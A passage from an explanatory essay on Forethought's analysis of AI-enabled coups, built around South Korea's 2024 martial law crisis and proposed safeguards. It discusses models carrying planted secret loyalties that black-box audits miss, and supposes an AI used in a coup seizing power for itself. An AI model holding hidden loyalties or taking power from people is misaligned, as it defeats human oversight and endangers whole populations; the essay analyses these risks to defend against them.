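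If several people must sign off on a military operation, it matters a great deal who they are. Yoon's defence minister was an old ally from his high school, and the heads of four military commands lost their posts on suspicion of helping him, according to Georgetown Security Studies Review. Requiring several signatures from within the executive branch might not have stopped Yoon, but requiring one from the Assembly's speaker would have. South Korea could hardly wait for the speaker if North Korea attacked, so it could require that signature only for operations against people inside the country.

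The third safeguard is to have independent auditors look for hidden loyalties. Forethought wants them to see a model's internal workings, training data and training code, as well as its answers. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) supports this. Auditors without such access mostly missed loyalties that researchers had planted, while checks of the training data reliably found them. Developers would also divide the work of training among separate teams and record a digital fingerprint of the finished weights, so that later tampering could be detected. These controls must apply even to the chief executive, who is the most likely culprit and usually has the power to switch them off.

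### Whether institutions would adapt

South Korea's institutions worked in 2024, and others may adapt to AI in time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that concentrated power alone does not show that a catastrophe will follow. Anyone who predicts one has to explain why the available means of correction would fail.

Forethought's explanation is that AI would replace the soldiers, officials and strikers who correct a leader today. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) likewise counts loyal automated armies and bureaucracies among the ways AI could concentrate power. But an army would probably need years to replace its soldiers, which would give a parliament that had been stormed time to set conditions. Forethought replies that the technology may improve very quickly, and that a war or other emergency could lead a government to skip the precautions.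 It also thinks countermeasures could make the risk very low if work on them starts early. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether institutions will adapt in time without being pushed.

### Whether force still needs people

As long as people fuel, arm and repair military robots, thousands of technicians could stop a robot army by refusing to work. Forethought expects robots to take over that work too, and cites a rough estimate that running a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour and could eventually cost less than $1.

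Forethought also answers that a plotter needs only a small part of the armed forces. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units did not intervene, and Yoon needed to control one building for a few hours. The mechanics who serviced the machines that afternoon would not have been at the building, and might not have known what the machines were for. They could have refused to work the next day, but by then the rest of the army might have accepted that Yoon had won. Partial automation would therefore help a plotter most in the first few hours and much less with governing afterwards.

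### Who decides when an AI refuses

After the crisis, The Diplomat (2025) argued that armies depend on the moral judgement of individual soldiers, who should not follow orders "like automatons". Each of Cho's men could make up his own mind. If an army gave such judgement to AI systems, whoever wrote their rules would gain some of that power, and a few people at a developer or a ministry would decide for every copy of a model at once.

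Forethought considers three ways to handle cases where the law is unclear and finds fault with all of them. If the AI follows the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, those people become too powerful. If it defers to a committee or a court, that body could stage a coup of its own. If it relies on its own reading of the text, a clever lawyer may find a loophole. Forethought's most confident advice is to test the systems on an enormous number of difficult cases before deployment. Testing would show what a system would do, but someone still has to decide which answers are right. Testers can now judge a system's response to Yoon's orders against the Constitutional Court's ruling, but that ruling did not exist on the night he gave them.

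The AI might also betray the plotter. A commenter in *AI-enabled coups*, an online discussion of the Forethought paper, argued that someone who seizes power with AI has to trust it completely, because he can't easily use people to keep it under control. A system with its own aims could then take over from him. Forethought agrees that such a coup might last only until the AI seized power for itself. This risk should discourage leaders who believe in it from attempting a coup.

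A legislature could settle part of the question in advance by requiring military AI to use no force against any branch of the state while the branches disagree about what is lawful. That would have been enough in South Korea, where parliament only needed to be left alone. The rule would work against Davidson's loyal tenth only if every system followed it. It would do little against slower executive coups like Venezuela's, where the branches stopped disagreeing after the head of state filled the courts and the legislature with his supporters.
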